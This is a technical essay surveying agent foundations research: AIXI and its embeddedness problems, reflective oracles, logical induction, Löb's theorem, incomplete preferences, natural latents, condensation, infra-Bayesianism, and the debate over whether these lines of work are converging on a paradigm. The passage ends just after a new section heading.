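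$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left( r_t + \cdots + r_m \right) \sum_{p \,:\, U(p,\,a_{1:m}) \,=\, e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $p$ is a computer program that might be generating the agent's environment, and $U$ is a universal computer that runs it. The last sum includes only programs that respond to the actions $a_1, \dots, a_m$ with exactly the percepts $e_1, \dots, e_m$, so any program that contradicts the agent's past experience is excluded. A program of length $\ell(p)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so each extra bit halves its weight and simpler explanations count for more. The bracket contains the total reward still to come. Each $\sum$ over percepts averages over what might happen next, and each $\max$ picks the best action in response. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the first action of the best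 plan.

A simplified AIXI has two buttons and considers only two programs. In the 10-bit program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. In the 12-bit program, the rewards are swapped. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the agent gives it a probability of 80% and presses left. If no reward comes, it rules out the shorter program and presses right from then on. The real AIXI does this with every possible program, a calculation no computer can carry out.

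AIXI is therefore an expected utility maximiser whose utility is total reward and whose beliefs come from weighing all programs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes the ideal endpoint of machine intelligence as "theoretically well understood". Hutter and Wyeth co-wrote the report, so this assessment comes partly from people who developed the theory.

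### An agent that is part of its world

AIXI is modeled as separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a video game player, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating the player. Each later $\max$ in the formula is valid only if the same agent is still there to choose. Suppose AIXI controls a robot, and pulling a lever replaces the robot's computer with one that always steers left. AIXI would plan as though it could still choose freely after pulling the lever.

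An embedded agent is also smaller than its world. If a toy world consists of five switches, three of which are the agent's memory, the world has 32 possible states and the memory has eight, so each memory state has to represent four world states on average. Such an agent can't hold a full description of its world, let alone compare every program that might be generating it.

Researchers have formalised this situation in different ways. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) treats the environment as a computation that also simulates the agent, and measures what the agent can do by the algorithmic complexity of its behaviour, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that reproduces that behaviour. A 2012 model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring represents the agent as only some of the bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter say this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness,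 but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

AIXI has a different problem when the world contains another agent like it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI considers only environments that a program can at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself is harder to compute than that. Suppose two AIXIs play matching pennies, a game in which each shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Each needs to predict its opponent, but none of the environments it considers contains that opponent.

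Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano worked out a remedy in 2015, called the reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult it. For example, a program can ask whether some program's chance of outputting 1 is above 50%. The oracle answers correctly unless the chance is exactly 50%, in which case it may answer at random.

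That last provision handles programs that do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that asks the oracle which output it is more likely to produce and then produces the other one. Any definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers at random, with equal odds, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle makes no error. Similarly, in matching pennies, each player can show heads half the time and correctly expect the same of the other.

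Researchers at MIRI used such an oracle to build a version of AIXI that is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. A program can also approximate such an oracle with guesses that eventually stop changing, though nobody can tell when they have. Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. They say its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also relies on reflective oracles for its embedded version of AIXI, so it too describes an ideal agent.

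Wyeth and Hutter also tried a more direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI predicts only its percepts and treats its actions as given. Joint AIXI treats actions and percepts as a single sequence, so it has to predict its own behaviour too. They studied it in an extremely simple environment that returns whatever bit the agent outputs, and proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this rule. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to one does let it learn every deterministic environment. They do not know whether this result extends to environments that involve chance, or whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that keep it from learning the rule.

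### Mathematical facts that an agent has not worked out

Nobody can calculate the digit of π at position $10^{100}$, so it seems sensible to put the chance that it is a 7 at one in ten. Standard probability theory does not allow this. The digit follows from the definition of π, so it is the same in every possible world, and the probability that it is a 7 has to be one or zero. A consistent agent would therefore have to know the answer already. This problem does not show up in AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, but every real agent has it.

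In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a method called logical induction. It treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the market price of a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true. If tickets on remote digits of π being 7 kept selling for five cents, a trader could buy them all and get steadily richer, since about one in ten would pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm, called a logical inductor, can set prices so that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If no efficient strategy can find a pattern in the digits, the ticket prices approach ten cents over a long run of digits.

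Logical induction shows that reasonable uncertainty about mathematics is possible in principle. But its guarantee holds only in the long run, so the probability it assigns to a statement at any particular step may be badly wrong, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. It also supplies only beliefs, so an agent needs another rule for choosing what to do.

### An agent that reasons about its own proofs

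An agent that knows its own program can have trouble with even very easy decisions. In *Embedded Agency*, Garrabrant and Abram Demski discuss an agent that may take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Before choosing, it looks for a proof of the statement $P$: "If I take the five, I get \$5, and if I take the ten, I get nothing." If it finds a proof, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Since $P$ looks false, one would expect the agent to take the ten.

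A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 leads to the opposite result. Write $\vdash P$ for "the system proves $P$", and $\Box P$ for the statement, inside the system, that $P$ is provable. Löb showed for any system with enough arithmetic that

$$\text{if } \vdash \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then } \vdash P.$$

In other words, if a system can prove that $P$ would be true if it were provable, the system can prove $P$ outright.

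Suppose that $P$ is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five, so it gets \$5 and the first half of $P$ is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the ten, and in ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves $P$, and the agent takes the five.

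Under expected utility theory, an agent should choose by comparing the results of its possible actions. This works when those results are given. An embedded agent has to work them out from a description of a world that includes the agent itself. If it can deduce which action it will take, then assuming it takes a different one produces a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows.

Löb's theorem also makes it hard to trust a successor. Suppose an agent wants to build a successor that acts only on what it can prove. To rely on the successor, the agent wants to show that whatever it proves is true. If both use the same formal system, the agent can show this only for statements it has already proved, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that will discover new things.

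Logical induction helps because it replaces proof with degrees of confidence. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, roughly, a logical inductor comes to trust its own later beliefs. They did not prove that a successor will keep its predecessor's goals, the property that matters most for safety. The problem of the two bills also remains in another form, because an agent that is nearly certain to take the five has little evidence about what would happen if it took the ten. One fix is to make the agent occasionally act at random, but this doesn't help when a single bad action could be fatal.

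### Options that an agent cannot rank

The usual defence of the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off. Suppose someone violates transitivity by preferring apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. Starting with an apple, they pay to swap it for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple again, which leaves them where they started but three pennies poorer. Some people expect advanced AI systems to maximise expected utility because an AI that did not could be exploited in this way.

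Completeness is harder to defend in this way. Suppose someone is choosing between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo and has no preference between them. If the Lisbon salary drops by €1,000 a year, they may still have no preference between the two, even though they prefer the original Lisbon job to the lower-paid one. Someone who was exactly indifferent at first would choose Oslo after the cut, so the two jobs are incomparable for this person.

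A money pump might then start with the person holding the Lisbon offer. They agree to swap it for Oslo, since neither is better. They then agree to swap Oslo for the lower-paid Lisbon job for the same reason, and have lost €1,000 a year.

But they can avoid the loss by following a rule of never accepting an option worse than one they have already given up. The person gave up the original Lisbon job, so they refuse the worse version and keep Oslo. Nobody can money-pump them, although their preferences are incomplete and, by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, no utility function represents those preferences. The drawback is that their choices depend on which options they have given up. Someone who had held the Oslo offer from the start could accept the worse Lisbon job without breaking the rule.

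*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* discusses whether this dependence on history is a defect. One character argues that competition gives systems that control resources a strong reason to be unpumpable, but no similarly strong reason to avoid path dependence. The other replies that they should avoid it because it can make them miss certain gains. For example, Ann and Bob are business partners who can each veto any deal. One deal would earn Ann \$2 and cost Bob \$1, and another would cost Ann \$1 and earn Bob \$2. Bob vetoes the first and Ann vetoes the second, although accepting both would leave each of them \$1 richer. If they agreed in advance to accept every deal that earns them more in total than it costs, they would do better, and would be acting as a single agent with a utility function.

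This is a good reason for the partners to make an agreement, but it does not show that every agent with incomplete preferences is making a mistake. The person with two job offers has not missed any guaranteed gain. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that much of the theory holds without the completeness axiom. An agent can have several utility functions and prefer one option to another only if all of them rank it higher. When they rank the options differently, they give the agent no reason to choose either one.

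### Whether the faults point to one better theory

Wyeth replied to the commenter that expected utility maximisation "works quite well for ideal agents". He does not expect a very clean theory for bounded agents, which have limited computing power, memory and time, and he sees no reason to assume that agency is like physics. He wrote that "there can simply be different paradigms for modeling different aspects of agency". The commenter conceded that the original argument had relied on there being a clean new paradigm for bounded agents, and said this was their main disagreement.

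Most of the anomalies fit Wyeth's description. An agent with unlimited resources outside its world can handle the bet on π and the five-switch world, so they do not show that the theory is wrong about such an agent. Incomplete preferences are the exception. An agent with unlimited computing power could still be unable to rank Lisbon and Oslo, so completeness is open to question even for ideal agents.

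A commenter in the same thread argued that flaws in one theory usually do point to a better one, and that a theory of bounded agents should turn into the theory of unbounded agents as the limits are removed. Wyeth answered that this shows only what a clean theory would look like if one existed. He is right about the logic, but the requirement is still a useful check on any proposed theory.

Wyeth also thought Einstein was a poor comparison, because Einstein had begun with a specific problem, that light has the same speed for all observers in steady motion. The commenter had also advised starting from specific anomalies, so the two sides agree more than either seemed to notice. But the commenter would start with the clearest anomalies, while Wyeth would start with those that matter most for safety, because he regards safety as an engineering problem like landing on the moon. The reply in the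 thread put AI safety at about the stage of the rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published 66 years before the first moon landing.

Another commenter objected that people before Darwin could have said that biology already had plenty of good concepts. Wyeth suspects that the theory of agency is more formal, complete and unified than biology was in 1800, though he admits he does not know the history well. The commenter replied that a biologist just after Linnaeus devised his system for classifying species might also have felt that the confusion was over. This is a fair warning, since people who lack an important concept often don't realize it.

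The work on AIXI looks like Kuhn's normal science. Wyeth and Hutter studied a known weakness using theorems that Hutter and two colleagues proved in 2011, got a definite answer and listed what remained open. The posts collected under *Agent foundations* include further work from 2025 and 2026 on embedded AIXI, logical induction and Löb's theorem. But only a small group shares this paradigm, and other researchers start from different mathematics.

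Whether the field has no paradigm or a faulty one affects what a newcomer should do. If there is none, mastering AIXI may be a poor use of a year, and it makes more sense to compare many kinds of agent and look for a definition that fits them. If expected utility maximisation is the paradigm, the newcomer should learn it thoroughly and then work on its anomalies. Those anomalies also provide test cases that nearly everyone accepts, which the search for a definition lacks. People argue about whether a bacterium is an agent, but almost nobody thinks an agent that wants money should take the five-dollar bill. A theory that gets this case wrong fails much as the definition of computation that left out Ackermann's function did.

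The commenter's view also implies that patching AIXI one fault at a time may be a mistake, because the faults could be early signs of what Kuhn called a crisis. Wyeth accepts patches if they help with safety, but he thinks solving all the anomalies might not be enough. He points out that even agents built on sound theory tend to become opaque as they run, so people could understand the design perfectly and still be unable to read what the agent has learned. He wants most researchers to work on narrower questions of that kind, while a few, such as Vanessa Kosoy, continue to work on agency as a whole.

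## The view that separate lines of work are converging

Wyeth expects different paradigms for different aspects of agency, but Abram Demski has begun to suspect that several lines of work are converging. He writes in *Research Reflections* (2025) that for most of his ten years in AI safety, he saw research partners start with a common project and slowly drift apart. He thinks that without a paradigm, researchers have to judge progress by their own taste, and eventually two people's tastes differ enough that they pursue different directions.

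Demski noticed a change in spring 2025, at an agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University. He gave roughly the same talk he had been giving for a year, but this time a conversation about it with Scott Garrabrant directly affected his research. He developed the resulting ideas in a paper for ILIAD, a conference on theoretical alignment research, and was surprised to find himself using two of Garrabrant's older theories and some of Andrew Critch's work on the boundaries of agents. Sam Eisenstat, a colleague from Demski's usual circle, wrote a paper on the nature of concepts for the same conference. The two papers use similar mathematics, and Demski hopes that combining them will help explain when it makes sense to model something as an agent.

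Demski calls the idea "only glimpsed murkily" and says others may not share his impression. Some people share it, at least in part. By his account, Steve Petersen was excited about bringing together four theories of abstraction, including Petersen's own. A commenter on the post had also felt for months that the field's tools had something important in common, but could not say what.

Garrabrant had earlier made a related claim, that successive groups at MIRI and John Wentworth were all studying one natural subject. He also pointed out that if Wentworth is aiming at nearly the same target as MIRI, then MIRI's lack of progress counts against Wentworth's prospects too. He thought it should count at least as much as if MIRI had worked on Wentworth's own project for half as long. He did not think the effect was large, because so few people had done the work.

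### Whether a paradigm leads to better ones

Wentworth's research programme, natural abstraction, is about why different minds might arrive at the same concepts. Raymond Arnold, who works on the discussion site LessWrong, asked him whether it was a good paradigm for AI alignment. Wentworth said it was not, but that it was likely to produce a paradigm closer to the right one. When Arnold asked how many paradigms away the right one was, Wentworth guessed "maybe 3".

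Arnold tells this story in *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* and uses it to argue that people should ask whether a line of research is likely to lead to better paradigms, as well as whether it is making progress on its own problems. He contrasts Wentworth's work with AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may have harmful goals. Arnold recalls a dispute in which Ryan Greenblatt, an AI control researcher, valued control because it could help soon, while Wentworth doubted that it would lead to anything better. Arnold warns that he may be misremembering, and Greenblatt replied that he did not recall the exact conversation but found it plausible.

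Arnold admits that people may not be able to answer his question accurately. It is easier to answer for a programme that is several years old, because one can look at its results. But researchers may also disagree about whether a successor is better. A commenter argued that people agree much more easily that something isn't working than on what it fundamentally is, so a paradigm usually wins acceptance by solving a problem that everyone recognises. The commenter thought a new idea could occasionally win acceptance by clearing up everyone's confusion at once, as the Church–Turing thesis did.

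### Natural latents

Wentworth's programme has produced at least one successor to its early mathematics, the natural latent. He wrote in *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) that the biggest problem with the early mathematics was that it handled approximation poorly, and that natural latents had "basically solved" this. Natural latents are currently the best candidate for a shared primitive, a basic object that everyone in the field could build on.

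A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without being one of them. A doctor who sees a fever and a rash and infers measles is using measles as a latent variable. Two people can make identical predictions with different latent variables, so agreeing on predictions does not guarantee that they can translate each other's concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) derives conditions under which such translation is possible.

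Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but Alice explains them with a latent $\Lambda^A$ and Bob with a latent $\Lambda^B$. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out hers, whatever latent Bob happens to use. The answer depends on two conditions:

1. Mediation: $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$. For someone who knows $\Lambda$, seeing one observation gives no further help in predicting the other.
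2. Redundancy: $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Either observation is enough to work out $\Lambda$.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas that has reached equilibrium in a closed box. Small regions on the left and right have the same temperature, so measuring either one reveals it. Once someone knows the temperature, learning the exact motions of the molecules on the left gives them no further information about those on the right.

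A coin shows how this works with numbers. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 52% of the time. Alice watches 1,000 tosses and counts 531 heads, and Bob watches another 1,000 and counts 508. They estimate the coin's bias as 0.531 and 0.508. The typical error of such an estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

so both have recovered the bias about as accurately as one would expect.

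Let $X_1$ be Alice's tosses and $X_2$ be Bob's. The bias mediates between them. Before Alice knows the bias, her 531 heads lead her to expect that Bob will also get about 530. Once she learns that the bias is exactly 0.52, she expects Bob to get about 520, and her own count no longer affects her prediction. The bias is also nearly redundant, since either set of tosses gives roughly the same estimate of it.

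The bias is only nearly redundant because 1,000 tosses cannot determine it exactly. If Alice and Bob round their estimates to the nearest tenth, both get 0.5, but the rounded bias does not mediate as well. If Alice knows only that the bias is between 0.45 and 0.55, her count still helps her predict Bob's. Real cases usually involve a similar tradeoff, so the theorems have to allow for small errors. Wentworth and Lorell measure these errors in bits, using Shannon's entropy and a related quantity.

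Their first theorem is that any latent that mediates between the observations determines any latent that is redundant across them. A redundant latent can be read off either observation, so it is something the two have in common, and whatever they have in common must pass through the mediating latent. In the approximate version, if the mediation error is $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and the redundancy error is $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, someone who knows the mediating latent has at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about the redundant one.

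In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and finds the median of each, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. The two medians differ only if the coin is close to fair. On average, someone who has seen one batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other. The theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. The median is nearly redundant, but it isn't a natural latent because it does not mediate between the batches. Coins that land heads 60% and 90% of the time almost always have the same median, so even when the median is known, the details of one batch still help to predict the other.

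The second theorem is that, if Alice's latent mediates, she can be sure of the translation if and only if her latent is natural. The "if" part follows from the first theorem, because Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant. For the "only if" part, suppose Bob has no concept of bias and memorises every toss in $X_1$. His list mediates, because someone who already knows $X_1$ learns nothing more about $X_2$ by looking at $X_1$ again. Alice must therefore be able to recover her latent from $X_1$ alone. Bob could equally have memorised $X_2$, so she must also be able to recover it from $X_2$ alone. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

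The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they see into $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that they make the same predictions about both, though they may disagree about everything else. An AI that predicts the same observations better than people do would violate the second assumption. The theorem also assumes that each of their latents accounts for the whole connection between the observations. Even then, a natural latent may not exist, because an exact one requires the observations to share some quantity that can be read off either of them, and to be independent once that quantity is known. Even if a translation exists, Alice and Bob still have to find it.

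Alice and Bob also only make predictions. They have no goals and make no choices, so natural latents could serve as a primitive for a theory of world models, but a theory of agents would need more. Wentworth does not claim otherwise. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) calls natural latents a "foothold" and says the search for the next one is wide open. For example, natural latents may identify which variables belong in a law about gases, but they reveal little about the law itself. They also indicate what information a mind needs to pass around, but not how it should represent that information.

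The update also asks why engineers and scientists so often use diagrams of parts with connections between them, and whether this format is natural for any high-level description. A commenter suggested that people use such diagrams because they cannot keep track of many interacting causes. Nobody draws one to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C instead of −96°C, because the diagram would need too many arrows. If the commenter is right, some concepts may look natural because of the limits of human minds, and a more capable AI might not use them.

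### Condensation

Eisenstat's theory, condensation, has a similar aim but deals with a whole system of concepts at once. Its basic elements are a set of questions and a collection of latent variables that help to answer them. Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), uses an imaginary information desk to explain the theory.

Suppose the clerks at the desk answer questions about fluid mechanics and population dynamics. Fluid mechanics needs 30 pages of its own, population dynamics needs 20, and both need the same 10 pages on differential equations. The clerks keep these pages in notebooks, label each notebook with the subjects it is relevant to, and fetch every notebook labelled with a subject the visitor asks about. They want to carry as few pages as possible. If they put everything in one notebook, they carry 60 pages even for a question about one subject. If they make one notebook per subject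 and copy the shared pages into both, they carry 70 pages for a visitor who asks about both. The best solution is to put the shared pages in a third notebook labelled with both subjects. They then carry 40 pages for fluid mechanics, 30 for population dynamics and 60 for both, which is the minimum in each case.

Ordinary compression makes a collection of information as small as possible, but people usually have to unpack a compressed file before they can look anything up in it. Condensation instead makes any part easy to look up, and this tends to separate the information into meaningful pieces. *Condensation and relevance* (2026) calls this property local relevance.

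In the mathematical version, latent variables replace the notebooks and entropy replaces the number of pages. For a set $S$ of questions, the score is

$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_{T \,:\, T \cap S \neq \varnothing} H(\Lambda_T \mid \text{latents above } \Lambda_T) \;\ge\; H(X_S)$$

Here $\Lambda_T$ is the latent whose labels are the questions in $T$. The latents above it have all of its labels and at least one more. $H(X_S)$ is the entropy of the answers to the questions in $S$, and no scheme can score below it. Eisenstat calls a condensation perfect if its score equals this bound for every set of questions. He proved that two nearly perfect condensations of the same questions must roughly correspond, so people who organise the same information well enough can translate between their concepts.

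*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) applies condensation to 36 points in a plane that form four clusters, arranged in two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores badly on most sets of points. A model with variables for the cluster centres, the group centres and the clusters' shared shape scores much better. A person looking at the picture would probably use the same concepts.

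Demski lists several limitations. Some information has no perfect condensation, or even an approximate one. The theory also ignores how much computation is needed. The rule that clerks must fetch every notebook with a matching label seems artificial, but without it the clerks could write a separate, compressed answer to every question and would have no reason to look for shared concepts. Taking storage space into account might give them a reason again, but Demski presents this only as a possible direction for research.

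In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat also says he would like examples that are "a bit less artificial" than his dice example, in which the latent variables are the biases of several dice and each observation can be the sum of rolls of two of them. The theory can handle this case, but a picture of a tree is harder. If a branch is tiny compared with the tree, an observer can work out the tree's position without looking at the branch, and the two concepts separate cleanly. If the branch and the tree are closer in size, the strongest form of his result may not apply. He hopes for weaker theorems in which each concept in one system corresponds to a few concepts in the other.

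### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for a different problem. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses and gives more weight to those that predict well. The usual guarantees that it will learn assume that one hypothesis on the list is true. This assumption is unrealistic for an embedded agent, which cannot store a complete description of its world. Learning theorists call this problem non-realizability, and Kosoy told the podcast AXRP (2021) that infra-Bayesianism was meant to deal with it.

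The basic object is a set of probability distributions where a Bayesian would use just one. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, uses the standard name credal set for a closed convex set of this kind (convex means that it includes every mixture of its members). The agent chooses the action whose expected utility is best in the worst case:

$$\max_a \min_{\mu \in K} \mathbb{E}_\mu[u(a)]$$

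where $K$ is the credal set, $\mu$ is a distribution in it and $u(a)$ is the utility of action $a$. One can imagine an adversary who picks the distribution after seeing what the agent has chosen.

For example, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they are betting on. A Bayesian with no reason to expect one colour more than the other in the second urn must give each a 50% chance, and so should not care which urn it is. But suppose someone thinks the chance of red in the second urn could be anything from 30% to 70%, and judges each bet by its worst case. With that urn, a ticket that pays \$100 for red is worth \$30 to them, and so is one that pays \$100 for black. Either ticket is worth \$50 with the first urn, so this person prefers the first urn for both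 bets.

Credal sets help with non-realizability because a hypothesis can describe one part of the world and leave the rest open, so a small agent can have true beliefs about a world it cannot fully describe. For example, an agent might learn that a lever pays out at least 60% of the time without knowing what controls it.

None of these ingredients was entirely new. Philosophers and statisticians had studied imprecise probability for decades, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published the right rule for learning from new evidence in 1993. A special rule is needed because an agent that updated every distribution in the set separately could later depart from its own best plan. Kosoy and Appel's main contribution was to combine these ideas with the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Kosoy explained in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism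 with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that this made it possible to generalise regret bounds, which limit how much an agent loses because it has to learn about its environment.

Several papers have since extended this work. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that make predictions about only one recommended action. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies a learner that has to discover the credal set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares infra-Bayesian agents with conventional ones.

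Infra-Bayesianism and natural abstraction both do fairly well on Arnold's test, but in different ways. Wentworth's natural abstraction programme replaced its early mathematics with natural latents, and Eisenstat then developed something more general. Infra-Bayesianism has kept its basic concept and produced a series of well-defined problems about it, which is closer to what Kuhn called normal science.

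### Which theorems connect these theories

If these lines of work are converging, there should be theorems that connect them. Gillen and Chiang proved several for condensation and natural latents. Any approximate natural latent gives an approximate condensation, with at most twice the error. Conversely, an approximate condensation gives a weaker kind of natural latent for any group of observations, which an observer can recover from all but one of those observations. It gives an ordinary natural latent if smaller parts of the group have almost nothing extra in common. They also showed, as a special case of Eisenstat's theorem, that two natural latents for the same observations must agree.

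Another theorem connects imprecise probability to AIXI. Some programs that AIXI considers stop producing output, and no algorithm can reliably filter them out. As a result, AIXI might assign a 40% chance to the next observation being 0 and 40% to its being 1, leaving 20% unassigned. The missing 20% can be interpreted as the agent's chance of dying, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that treating it as ignorance is just as natural. The chance of a 1 could then be anything from 40% to 60%, which describes a credal set.

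Suppose that a 1 brings a reward of 1 and a 0 brings nothing. The expected reward is 0.4 if the missing 20% means death, with no reward, and also if it means ignorance and the agent assumes the worst. Wyeth and Hutter proved that AIXI's usual way of valuing its total reward matches a standard calculation from imprecise probability. The two interpretations can give different answers for more general goals.

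| Theory | What it takes as basic | Problem it addresses | Connected by theorem to | No known bridge to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural latents | A variable that mediates between observations and can be recovered from each | When one mind's concepts translate into another's | Condensation, in both directions | Infra-Bayesianism, AIXI |
| Condensation | Latent variables labelled with the questions they help to answer | How to organise information into concepts | Natural latents, in both directions | Infra-Bayesianism, AIXI |
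| Infra-Bayesianism | A set of probability distributions | How to learn and act when no complete hypothesis is true | AIXI, but only through imprecise probability | Natural latents, condensation |
| AIXI | All programs, with more weight on shorter ones | How an ideal agent should act in an unknown environment | Imprecise probability | Natural latents, condensation |

The connection between AIXI and infra-Bayesianism is weaker than the one between natural latents and condensation. It involves the mathematics underlying infra-Bayesianism, but not the learning guarantees that Kosoy and Appel added. A full infra-Bayesian version of AIXI would need a way to measure how complicated an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is. *Infra-Bayesian logic* describes several attempts to build a formal language for this purpose, none of which worked.

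The theories form two pairs, and no theorem appears to connect one pair to the other. Natural latents and condensation are about which concepts a mind should have, while infra-Bayesianism and AIXI are about how an agent should learn and choose. An agent has to do both, so the pairs don't contradict each other, and someone may yet connect them. For now, the field is closer to Wyeth's expectation of different paradigms for different aspects of agency than to a single theory. In the early theory of computation, by contrast, several definitions of the same thing turned out to be equivalent.

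### Convergence or influence

Even where theorems connect two theories, the people who developed those theories may have influenced each other. Garrabrant thinks people arrive at the same subject independently, and his argument depends on that. If they got their ideas from one another, their agreement is much weaker evidence that agency is a natural subject.

Natural latents and condensation are poor evidence of independent discovery. Demski describes Eisenstat's technical work as an extension of Wentworth's. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of AI safety research, lists both under one heading and estimates that the whole area has the equivalent of one to ten people working full-time. It also lists a paper that Eisenstat co-wrote with Garrabrant. Gillen and Chiang wrote their comparison during a research residency that Iliad helped to run. A commenter who had helped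 to start ILIAD told Demski that the founders already believed there was more convergence than people assumed, so one of the meetings where Demski noticed convergence was created by people who expected it.

Wyeth's route to imprecise probability is a better case for convergence. In *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* (2025), he describes starting from a small technical difference between two definitions of an agent's expected reward and arriving at the mathematics that Kosoy and Appel had started from. But this mathematics was already well established, so the case shows only that the same tool was useful for two problems. Many fields use probability theory without sharing a paradigm.

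Researchers in mainstream machine learning also study when data determine the hidden concepts behind them. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) proves that a learner can identify such concepts if the classes of data are diverse enough. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires, 2026) gives a general theorem that makes such guarantees easier to prove. The conditions in these papers look different from mediation and redundancy. If someone proved that both sets of conditions pick out the same concepts, that would be stronger evidence of a natural subject than agreement within a group of researchers who meet every year.

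Influence still helps form a field, because a paradigm in Kuhn's sense needs a group whose members build on each other's results. Demski had found the work of Garrabrant and Wentworth interesting for years, but only recently began to see it as something he could use. That is a good sign that a community is forming, though it may be a small one. He says that the work of Sahil, another close colleague, still feels separate. The closest he comes to discussing infra-Bayesianism is mentioning a similarity between his new paper and some of Appel's work on decision theory.

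### A forecast for the end of 2025

In late 2023 Thane Ruthenis, an independent researcher, was fairly optimistic that agent foundations would produce a robust solution to alignment by about 2030, and expected "intermediate solid results" by the end of 2025. His forecast depended on a theory of abstraction, which would explain how minds simplify the world. He reasoned that perception works backwards from observations to their causes, and planning works backwards from goals to the actions that would bring them about. If these are the same kind of operation, a theory of abstraction would cover both. He suspected that this theory was the last major piece missing from agent foundations, and that the remaining work would be hard but well defined enough to hand over to a large group of mathematicians and engineers.

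Ruthenis returned to the forecast in *Research Agenda* (September 2025) and wrote that he was "pretty satisfied" with how it was turning out. By then he no longer thought researchers were on track to solve the full alignment problem, because too few people could do the work and there was too little time. His new plan was to build a powerful world model that people could read and that contained no agent, and then use its knowledge to find a way out of the danger.

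He divided the task into three problems. The first is to learn an abstraction from many examples, such as the concept of a cell from the molecules in cells. Wentworth and Lorell work on this problem, and he considered its theory well developed. The second is to recognise a familiar abstraction in a new form, as when the same kind of selection pressure acts on both animals and companies. He thought he understood this problem but had not yet formalised it. The third is to find suitable examples in raw data automatically, for which he had only preliminary ideas.

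The forecast can't be scored exactly because Ruthenis did not say what would count as an intermediate result. A generous judge could count Eisenstat's 2025 theorem on condensation, which is solid. Natural latents count for less because, although Wentworth and Lorell's paper appeared in September 2025, they were already the programme's "big thing" at the end of 2023, according to *The Plan − 2024 Update*. That was about when Ruthenis made his forecast. More importantly, his optimism rested on a theory of abstraction that would leave only technical work, and at the end of 2025 Wentworth was still looking for the next foothold. By that standard, the field was behind Ruthenis's schedule. Ruthenis himself did not describe the field as converging. Two months before Demski's post, he wrote that most researchers disagreed with most others about where to start.

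## The view that the field should seek more agreement and focus, not a paradigm

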